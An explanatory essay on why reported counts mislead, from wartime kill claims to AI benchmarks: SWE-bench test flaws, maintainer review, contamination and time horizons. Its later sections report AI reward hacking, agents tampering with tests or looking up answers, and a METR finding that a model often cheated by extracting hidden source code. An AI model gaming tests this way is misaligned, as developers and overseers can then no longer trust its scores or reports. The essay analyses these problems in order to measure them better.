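Outsiders cannot settle other parts of the exchange. Barry claimed that Corley's staff could support only 77 tank strikes and had reached 93 by reclassifying 16 repeated hits as separate kills. Aubin answered that the 77 were in addition to the 26 wrecks, and that ten tanks appeared in both groups. Both explanations add up to 93. Subtracting Aubin's ten duplicates from the 77 also gives the 67 in NATO's published breakdown, which supports his account, but a reader would need the list of strikes to be sure.

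Barry and Aubin gave conflicting figures for weapons. Barry wrote that NATO had used 956 munitions against tanks, only 40 of them precision-guided. Aubin wrote that precision weapons accounted for 81.7% of the tank kills, which would be 76 of the 93 tanks, or nearly two tanks for every guided weapon in Barry's count. Either at least one of these figures is wrong, or the two men were counting different things.

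Barry wrote that the team had visited virtually every site where a pilot claimed a kill, and had found few wrecks, no debris in the craters and no marks from dragging or towing. He thought it plausible that the Serbs had removed damaged vehicles, but not that they would "vacuum every crater".

### The Air Force's answer

Aubin mainly objected that *Newsweek* had used a survey of what was left on the ground as a count of hits. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Duvall, the ground team's deputy leader, told him that "our job was not to account for successful strikes". The team had gone to study how well the munitions worked. Barry disputed this and said that Clark had sent the team to test the Serb claims. But Lambeth quotes the team's written plan, under which checking NATO's damage assessments was "beyond the scope of this survey".

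The team also arrived late, at least four weeks after each strike and in some cases three months after. Armies routinely clear damaged equipment from a battlefield to repair it or strip it for parts. The Serbs could do this throughout the war and during their withdrawal from 10 to 20 June. Grant writes that they brought in about a hundred heavy transporters for the withdrawal. Corley showed reporters a video of transporters carrying armoured vehicles and other equipment under tarpaulins.

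This is a serious argument, but the Serbs had less than three months to remove most of the tanks. By Grant's account, NATO had accepted strikes on only 11 tanks by 30 April, the 38th day of the war. Strikes on the other 82 came later, so the Serbs had at most seven weeks to remove those tanks, and less than three weeks for any that NATO hit in June.

Barry wrote that the Yugoslav army had no heavy lifting gear in Kosovo during the war, and that intelligence analysts had watched perhaps 90% of the withdrawal and identified only a few damaged vehicles. Aubin replied that the analysts could not have seen equipment that had already left and could have missed damage under a tarpaulin.

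The accusation of a cover-up is the weakest part of *Newsweek*'s case. Barry quoted Clark saying he could not go to NATO's political leaders and admit "we made a mistake". If the quotation is accurate, Clark had a strong motive to prefer a higher number. But Clark and Corley had announced the 26 wrecks themselves in September 1999, eight months before the *Newsweek* story. Lambeth, who called the bombing of Serb ground forces "essentially a failure", thought the accusation overblown.

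### What does a missing wreck prove?

A missing wreck is evidence against a hit only so far as a hit would have left something for the inspectors to find. If the Serbs removed nothing, the 26 wrecks were all the tanks and self-propelled guns that NATO had put out of action. If they drove or hauled away half of those it had hit, the true number was 52. To get from 26 to 93, they must have taken away 67 of the 93, or 72%:

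vehicles hit = wrecks found ÷ (1 − share removed)

*Newsweek*'s reading is right only if the share was close to zero, and NATO's only if it was close to three quarters. Nobody measured the share, but it could have been high even if few tanks were towed, because a tank with a broken track may need only a few hours' work before it can drive away.

The craters are better evidence than the wrecks, because an army has good reason to recover a tank but little reason to pick up splinters of metal. A crater with no debris therefore suggests that the bomb missed or hit something flimsier than a tank. Corley told reporters that a crater containing shrapnel and oil, with scars in the earth leading to a road, would help confirm a strike. In September he had said that such scars were visible in several places. Barry called this a distortion of the team's findings, and Nardulli and colleagues also write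 that the team found no drag marks.

An unsearched site is not evidence against a claim, so the team's coverage also matters. Nardulli and colleagues write that the team visited almost all the sites in the pilots' reports, but Lambeth writes that it investigated about 60% of the claimed hits. If Lambeth is right, the team could have missed many wrecks.

The two RAND reviews come closest to an outside view, although the US Army paid for one and the US Air Force for the other. Grant explains that the services had a stake in the findings, because if aircraft had hit almost nothing, advocates of land forces could argue that only soldiers can stop an enemy army. This makes it significant that Lambeth, writing for the Air Force, agrees with the Army's reviewers that the damage was modest. Nardulli and colleagues conclude that the extent of the damage "remains uncertain", but that the attacks probably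 destroyed few vehicles outright. They doubt that the Serbs would have risked moving useless wrecks under air attack, and they note that the departing units looked fit to fight.

Nardulli and colleagues also looked at the arms declarations that Yugoslavia had to make every year under a regional treaty. The country declared 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 at the start of 2000. That drop of nine seems to support Pavkovic, but the ground team had found 14 wrecked tanks in Kosovo alone. The declarations therefore can't be a full record of losses, unless Yugoslavia replaced some tanks or the wrecks included types that the treaty didn't cover. The researchers treat the declarations only as a rough sign of the trend.

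A stock count like the one for trucks in Laos does not help either. Lambeth cites a report that NATO observers saw 220 tanks leave on trucks and transporters. Estimates of how many tanks the Serbs had in Kosovo range from about 300 to 400, which leaves about 80 to 180 unaccounted for. Some of these may have driven out or left before anyone was counting. Nardulli and colleagues write that nobody counted the equipment crossing the border.

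### One pilot's strikes from the ground

In 2010 a former A-10 pilot went back to Kosovo to look at six places he had attacked. *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) describes two of the strikes in detail. In one, on 8 April 1999, the pilot fired a missile at what he took to be a self-propelled gun in a small convoy. Two brothers from the village told him that the missile had hit a self-propelled gun, which burned so completely that nothing remained to remove, and that either the Serbs or NATO's peacekeepers had towed away other damaged vehicles.

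On 12 May he had bombed a long metal barn. Intelligence reports put tanks in the village, and he could see muddy tracks leading to the barn from earthworks of the kind that sheltered tanks. He counted the attack as a success for over a decade, until the family who owned the farm told him that the tanks had left the day before and that the fire had killed their 60 sheep. Every clue he relied on had been correct. An infrared satellite would have recorded the same flash if the tanks had still been inside.

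Haun calls his evidence anecdotal and biased. He chose sites near main roads, partly for fear of unexploded bombs, so he did not visit the areas where the Serbs placed many of their decoys. He was also asking about his own work. His memory does support the Air Force on one point. Of all the vehicles and guns he attacked, the Serbs abandoned only those he hit in the final days.

The evidence supports a count of about 26 destroyed tanks and self-propelled guns, assuming that aircraft wrecked all of them. It does not support the Pentagon's June claim of around 120 destroyed, nor does it show that aircraft hit only 14. The figure of 93 could be roughly right as a count of hits if most of them did only repairable damage. *Questions Surface Over NATO's Revised Take on the War in Kosovo* (Los Angeles Times, 2000) quotes an officer who had reviewed the evidence as calling that figure "a real stretch".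 The records that might settle the matter were classified.

In the same article, a NATO spokesman said that battle damage in past wars had sometimes been overstated three or four times over, and that NATO's correction was far smaller. The correction from 120 to 93 was small, but both figures were NATO's own, and the June figure was 4.6 times the number of wrecks. Press reports could be just as imprecise. The Independent's *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* reported that the investigators had logged only 58 accurate strikes, against 744 that NATO had confirmed, but the ground team had recorded the equipment that remained at the sites, not the number of successful strikes.

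Several commanders thought the tank count was the wrong measure. General Joseph Ralston, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the tank "an irrelevant item in the context of ethnic cleansing", because a few soldiers in a stolen car could terrorise a village. Haun adds that if air attack frightens an army into hiding its tanks, pilots will find few to destroy. A low count can therefore mean that the bombing failed or that it worked. In Kosovo the expulsions continued until the bombing ended.

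### Patriot missiles in the Gulf War

In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army used Patriot missiles to defend Saudi Arabia and Israel against Iraqi Scud missiles. On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Patriot factory that the system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged, a success rate of 98%. After the war, the Army claimed 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, and in April 1992 it lowered these figures to about 70% and 40%.

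The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the Army's evidence in September 1992. It reported that the Army had high confidence that about 25% of engagements had resulted in a warhead kill, and that only about 9% were supported by the strongest evidence. This evidence was either Scud wreckage with damage from a Patriot or radar data showing debris in the air after the Patriot exploded.

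The first claim was about eleven times the 9% share with the strongest evidence, but that share is not an estimate of how many Scuds the Patriots destroyed. The GAO concluded that no one could determine the true rate from the data. The 9% would leave out any Scud that a Patriot destroyed without leaving usable evidence, much as inspectors would miss a destroyed tank that the Serbs had hauled away.

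The gap arose mainly because the Army had counted near approaches and explosions. A Patriot explodes when its fuse senses a target nearby, and the system could then record a "probable kill" even if the missile had exploded too far away to harm the warhead. An Army general later told Congress that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths.

### The air battle of 15 September 1940

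British fighter pilots had a much better view of their targets than the crews over Laos or Kosovo, but they still overcounted. German bombers made two large attacks on London on 15 September 1940, and the Air Ministry announced that the defenders had destroyed 185 German aircraft. After the war, German records showed a loss of about 60. Winston Churchill gave the figure as 56 in his memoirs, which would mean the British had claimed 3.3 aircraft for every one destroyed.

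The main cause was duplicate claims. Several fighters might fire at the same bomber within a minute, and each pilot who then saw it fall could honestly claim it. This happened more often in fights with more fighters. Pilots also claimed bombers that trailed smoke into cloud but got home.

Records that the Germans kept for their own use settled the number of aircraft they lost in 1940. Wrecks again could not settle it, because many aircraft came down in the sea. German units reported their losses to the air force's supply staff to get new aircraft, so a unit that concealed a loss risked going without a replacement. Pavkovic, by contrast, intended his figure of 13 tanks for the press.

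## Why do reported counts tend to err in the reporter's favour?

Most of the first figures in these wartime cases were too high, and the people who published them gained from high numbers. Some may have lied, but several of the mechanisms that lead to overcounting also affect honest people.

The simplest reason is double counting, which inflated British claims of enemy aircraft shot down in 1940. Two pilots could each claim the same bomber, but two downed bombers were rarely reported as one, so the errors didn't cancel out. Similarly, if an AI system finds the same software flaw in ten separate runs and its developer adds up the reports, one flaw is counted ten times.

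The counting rule can also change while the name of the count stays the same. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the Vietnam War, gives an example where a lower number was favourable. In September 1967 the US military command in Vietnam (MACV) put enemy strength at 295,840, although the evidence pointed to well over 400,000. In October MACV raised its figures for guerrillas and support troops but stopped including militias and political workers, and the total fell to 235,852. Anyone who compared the two months without reading the definitions would have thought the enemy had lost a fifth of its strength. An AI developer could create a similar appearance of improvement by allowing an agent three attempts at each task when last year's agent had one.

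Some cases are ambiguous, and counting them all the same way distorts the total. Suppose 100 runs clearly succeeded, another 40 could be read either way, and half of those 40 were real successes. Counting all 40 as successes gives 140 instead of 120. A reviewer could defend each decision separately without noticing that they all raised the count.

Failures may leave no record. From 1967 the Americans graded hamlets in South Vietnam by how firmly the government controlled them. If the government had lost a hamlet completely, it might no longer recognise it as a hamlet, and the count of enemy-held hamlets would then omit it. The first report covered 11,830 hamlets, and the Americans found hundreds more in the following months. In AI testing, a run that crashes before the script writes its result can be left out of the count in the same way.

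People also check bad news more carefully than good news. In May 1967 the intelligence chief of MACV, the US military command in Vietnam, was ready to double the estimate of the enemy's political workers and raise the figures for guerrillas and militia by more than half. His commander, General William Westmoreland, blocked the change and ordered a review. The old figure for political workers, 39,175, had not changed in over a year and had almost no research behind it.

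Looking for errors only when a result is disappointing can bias it even if every correction is right. A scoring script might have ten bugs, five that raise an agent's score and five that lower it. A developer who gets a disappointing score looks for bugs, fixes some that lowered it, and stops when the score looks about right, leaving in place the bugs that raised it.

### The body count

Rewards make this worse, and the best-known example is the body count in Vietnam. The US command, MACV, hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so it pressed its units for high counts of enemy dead. Officers who reported low counts risked their promotions. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded US forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled telling callers after a battle that he didn't know the body count. They told him to make one up, and eventually he would say 250.

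In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. *Post-War Truth Telling*, by Frank Jones of the US Army War College, reports that 64% replied and that 61% of those called the counts "often inflated", which is at least 39% of all the generals surveyed. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one respondent who wrote that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command.

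The survey shows that senior officers thought inflation was common, but it can't show how much the counts were inflated. Kinnard later put the result more strongly. According to his obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), he told The Washington Post that 61% had called the count "grossly exaggerated".

Captured documents give some idea of the size of the error. In a January 1968 study reprinted in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975), analysts in Thayer's Pentagon office used 84 enemy documents, including strength reports and mess accounts, to work out what share of a unit died in action each month. They multiplied these rates by MACV's estimates of enemy strength and got 127,400 killed from 1965 to 1967, while the official count was 179,100. The analysts suggested that the gap might come from double counting,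 faulty counts and the inclusion of dead civilians.

In October they repeated the work with 136 documents and estimated 138,100 killed from 1965 to June 1968, about half the official count. They also found that their January study had mistakenly left out any report in which a unit recorded no deaths, which had inflated the estimate.

Their method is also weak because it relies on MACV's figures for enemy strength. If those figures were too low, the estimate of deaths was too.

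*The War in Numbers* disputes that the total was badly inflated. American artillery and bombs killed many soldiers in places that nobody inspected afterwards, and the enemy often carried off its dead. The chapter judges that these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones. Vietnam's government has said that the communist side lost 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing, which is not obviously inconsistent with the American claim of 851,000 killed between 1965 and 1972.

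This is hard to reconcile with the captured documents, because a unit's own records should include men killed by artillery. Neither side has strong evidence. The Vietnamese figures look like rough estimates, and the documents are a small, possibly unrepresentative sample. The body count was a poor record of bodies actually counted, but it may still have been close to the number of deaths.

A commentary on the website War on the Rocks defends Westmoreland by arguing that he knew the body count's limits and that it was one of many measures in use. That may well be true, but an officer whose promotion depended on the count would still have had a reason to inflate it.

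### Picking the highest score

A reported score can be too high even if nobody miscounts anything, because somebody chose it for being high. Suppose a system's score P is its true quality T plus random noise, such as luck in which tasks it happened to get. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for what to expect when quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution. With both centred on zero, it becomes:

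expected T given P = P × var(T) ÷ (var(T) + var(noise))

Here "var" is the variance, a measure of spread, and the fraction is the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and noise both have a variance of 1, the fraction is one half. The top 1% of systems by score then average about 3.8 on P but only 1.9 on T, so they are much better than average, but by half as much as their scores suggest.

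The table below applies this to a test of 100 tasks. Agents average a 50% success rate on it, and luck moves a score by about five points (one standard deviation). In the second column, the developer runs a single agent several times and reports the best run. In the last two columns, the developer tries several agents whose true success rates also vary by about five points.

| Number tried | One agent: best run | Several agents: best score | True rate of the agent with the best score |
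|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 58% | 54% |
| 20 | 59% | 63% | 57% |
| 100 | 63% | 68% | 59% |

With a single agent, the whole gain is luck, because the agent's true rate is 50% in every run, whereas about half the gain is real with several agents. Trying 100 prompts with one model is like trying 100 agents, but nearly all of the gain is luck if the prompts barely change the model's true rate.

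A developer who picks the highest-scoring setup can correct the resulting bias by running that setup again on new tasks and reporting only the second score. Otherwise, readers need to know how many models, prompts and runs the developer tried.

### When the count becomes the target

Selection chooses among existing systems, whereas training a system to score well changes the system and can make the count a worse measure of the target quantity.

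The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor.

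A count can favour the reporter even when it is accurate. In 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons. The patrols concentrated on crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, instead of the waters where they were more likely to find the enemy. The searches were real, but the count had become a worse guide to how well the patrols were doing their job.

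Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. The regressional variant is the selection effect described above, for example when a developer picks the best of 20 agents and believes its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes this variant as seemingly the easiest to overcome, because someone who knows how noisy the scores are can correct for it.

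In the extremal variant, the count tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. A model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score depends partly on acceptability and partly on an irrelevant feature that the third answer triggers. It ranks the two common answers correctly but ranks the rare third answer highest. Before training, the model's answers have an average acceptability of 0.74. If training pushes hard enough towards the highest score, the model gives the third answer almost every time and the average falls to 0.4.

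The causal variant occurs when the count and the goal are usually correlated but raising the count does not advance the goal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an experiment by Wahi in which changing a prompt raised a system's score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had only learned to imitate the expected wording, and it identified defects no more precisely than before.

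In the adversarial variant, someone with a different aim exploits the measure. The usual AI example is a coding agent that passes by tampering with the tests.

### Reward models and over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured what happens as a proxy is optimised more strongly. They studied reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements for the experiment would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of the humans and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and used these as proxies.

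They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed a simple curve:

gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

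Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write, α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors erode that gain. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, which raises the largest d only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Larger proxies and more training data generally gave better gold scores.

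The selection formula can't explain the fall, because under it true quality always rises with the score, only more slowly. So either the noise had a different distribution or one of the other variants was at work. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that Goodhart's law is weak when the errors are normally distributed. But if a few errors are enormous, and large errors are more common than equally large differences in true quality, then higher scores go with lower quality among the top scores.

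The 2022 experiment used models from the GPT-3 family, and no human judged whether the answers really got worse. Later work has found similar declines in other settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports them for methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It also reports that retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but that each round helps less.

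*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among a model's answers. The analysis found that, depending on the conditions, true reward can rise and then fall, improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Some grading errors don't affect the selection. For example, if a grader adds five points to every answer's score, the same answer is still selected.

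A proxy's accuracy matters most on the answers that optimisation favours. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues this for the best answers, whereas earlier analyses looked at the proxy's overall error. A grader that was 95% accurate on ordinary outputs may therefore be much less accurate on the outputs of a system that developers trained to get high scores from it.

### Counts that err low

Reported counts can also be too low. A strict test can miss most of the real successes, as Zheng and Hsu's crude grader did. People who fear being embarrassed by a false claim may demand so much proof that they reject true ones. Tallies also leave out events that nobody sees, whatever the reporter would prefer, such as the trucks that burned in Laos after a strike whose results nobody observed.

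Officials sometimes tighten a rule against their own interest. Early in 1967 an American intelligence conference decided that MACV, the American military command in Vietnam, should count only prisoners in camps as captured, instead of everyone its troops had detained. The conference also lowered the allowances for enemy soldiers who died of wounds or deserted without being recorded. Thayer shows that these changes cut the estimate of enemy losses by about 550 a week, or roughly a quarter, although the body count stayed the same.

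An undercount can also favour the reporter if the things counted are unwelcome. When the Tet Offensive began at the end of January 1968, MACV's figure for North Vietnamese troops in the South was 55,744. By July it had admitted that there had been 93,501. *The War in Numbers* suggests that an honest figure in January might have led people to take warnings of an attack more seriously.

The direction of the error therefore has to be established from evidence in each case, and the reporter's interest is only a reason to look for that evidence. South Vietnam's army had a strong interest in showing how hard it was fighting, yet it underreported its own combat deaths. Its reports counted only men who died soon after they were hit. Adding those who died later of their wounds raised the 1966 total from 9,469 to 11,953. The low figures had encouraged American complaints that the South Vietnamese were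 not doing their share of the fighting. A flat discount like the one officials applied to truck claims would have made these figures even less accurate.

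## How well do automated tests measure what AI coding systems can do?

Automated tests of coding agents also err in both directions. They pass some code that a software project's maintainers would reject and fail some code that works. Much of the evidence for both kinds of error comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that AI developers adopted as a standard measure of coding ability.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

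Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue (a bug report or request) that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix. It writes a patch, a set of changes to that code, without seeing the tests.

A script applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the issue. The second set passed on the old code and should still pass if the patch has not broken anything those tests cover. A patch gets credit only if it passes every test in both sets.

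Many of the original tasks were unclear or had unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). "Verified" in SWE-bench Verified refers to the tasks, and only the tests check the agents' patches.

Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the reviewers expected an experienced engineer to need less than an hour for about 90% of them. Nearly half of all the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

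The tests for each issue came with the human programmer's fix and were meant to check that particular fix, so a different fix can be correct and still fail. A bad fix can also pass if it handles the cases the programmer thought of. The script runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere and still pass.

### What would maintainers accept?

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers came from three SWE-bench projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. The oldest model dated from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks. For each patch, a maintainer decided whether to merge it into the project or ask for changes, without being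 told whether a person or an AI had written it.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR treated 68% as the score of a fully acceptable set of patches and divided the models' scores by it. If maintainers accepted patches for 34% of a model's tasks, its adjusted score was 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches passed the tests.

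The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below. These gaps imply that the average model scored about 58% on the tests, while maintainers accepted about 23% of its patches, or 33% after adjustment. On those averages, maintainers rejected about 60% of the patches that had passed the tests, or about 42% after adjustment. METR says maintainers would not merge "roughly half" of the passing patches.

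In terms of the equation for 1,000 runs, METR set the maintainers' sensitivity at 68% and assumed that they never accepted a bad patch. If they sometimes did, the models' true rate would be lower. With only 47 human patches, the acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. METR's error margins leave out this uncertainty, and including it would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points.

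The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect either weak tests or a strict reviewer.

Some rejected patches were clear false positives because they did not fix the issue, or fixed it but broke other code. In other cases the maintainer objected to the quality of the code, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were never meant to detect such problems. The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

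Fussiness about style does not seem to explain the gap. METR also counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores by this standard were still roughly half their test scores.

METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

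The study gives little evidence on whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, but only 4.1 points faster (standard error 12.1) among models that were the best available when they came out.

A newer experiment found a similar gap using stricter tests instead of human reviewers. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern University asked agents to patch 112 real security bugs. The newest model they tried stopped the crash in about 90% of cases, but only about 61% of its patches passed the tests that maintainers wrote for the real fix. For one bug in the programming language PHP, a patch could stop the crash by rejecting any unusual input, including input PHP is supposed to handle.

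Scores can depend heavily on the instructions an agent receives. In the same experiment, telling the agent how to build and test the code raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points.

Maintainers also miss faults in the patches they accept. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 patches by agents after projects had merged them. The odds that an agent's patch needed a later fix were 1.62 times the odds for human patches in the same projects.

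### Correct patches that fail

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches from 27 tasks, and found only one task in which the tests had rejected a valid patch. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and even if it had, one task in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 20%.

OpenAI found many more faulty tests when it looked at tasks that models tended to fail. Its February 2026 audit covered 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

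In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch did not need. One pylint task asked for a new feature, and its tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned. An agent that wrote the feature correctly but gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the issue had not mentioned. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs.

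The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks OpenAI selected, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those tasks were impossible to pass honestly and all the others were sound, a perfect agent would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining failures could have been due to flawed tasks. Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, after reading 40 that none of the top five agents had solved.

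METR concentrated on patches that had passed the tests, so it found false positives, while OpenAI looked at tasks that models often failed, so it found mostly false negatives. A rough calculation suggests that false positives were the larger error for the models METR studied. If 16% of their tasks also had faulty tests, and every model had written an acceptable patch for all of those tasks, the average adjusted acceptance rate would rise from 33% to 49%, which is still below the test score of 58%. False negatives could be the larger error for stronger models that fail few tasks with sound tests.

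OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Human engineers, five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

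Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests so lenient that incomplete fixes passed. The engineers named lenient tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Neither group looked at tasks the filter had not flagged, so the benchmark may contain more broken tasks.

If all the broken tasks had been impossible, no agent could have honestly scored more than about 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so agents must have passed some of them. They may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed what a strict test required, or already seen the answer.

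OpenAI has a stake in these findings, because a faulty benchmark makes its models' failures look less serious. But it also published evidence that its own models had seen some of the answers.

### Answers in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated if a model has seen its tasks or answers during training. SWE-bench is especially prone to this because its issues and fixes are public, and half of those in the Verified set date from 2020 or earlier.

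OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized task content, with up to 15 attempts per task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers.

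This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not show how many points they gained from having seen them. The gain also depends on the tests, because overly strict ones favor models that have seen the answers. If a test requires a name that the issue doesn't mention, an agent that remembers the original fix can pass where an equally skilled agent that hasn't seen it would fail.

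An agent can also look up the answer during the test. In the Northwestern experiment, one agent with web access found the official fix within its first four actions. Another searched the project's history for a related fix and copied it almost line for line, which a human developer might reasonably have done too.

Private code avoids most of these problems. The data company Snowflake built 65 tasks from its own engineers' merged changes, nearly all of them to private code. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports that the best agent solved 62 of the tasks at least once in three attempts, which suggests that recent agents can do well without having seen the answers. But that agent was Snowflake's own product running Claude Opus 5, and solving a task at least once in three attempts is easier than solving it on the first. Snowflake also graded the patches with the hidden tests that came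 with each change, so the result does not show whether its engineers would have accepted the patches.

### One model, three time horizons

A percentage on SWE-bench does not show how difficult a task an agent can handle. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which expresses difficulty in human working time. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model itself usually works much faster.

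METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it calculates the figure. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take, then runs the agent six times on each task. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. These rates are averages, and success on individual tasks varies a great deal. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and never solved another third.

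A stricter grader can shorten the horizon considerably. If it cut the agent's success on half-hour tasks from 80% to 50%, the horizon would fall from two hours to 30 minutes. METR found a larger drop when it applied the method to its maintainer study. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because SWE-bench has few long tasks.

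Even a sixfold gap in time may exaggerate the difference in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If SWE-bench tasks behave the same way, much of the gap between 8 and 50 minutes adds little difficulty.

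In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on one counting rule (METR, 2026). The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

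| How METR scored the runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

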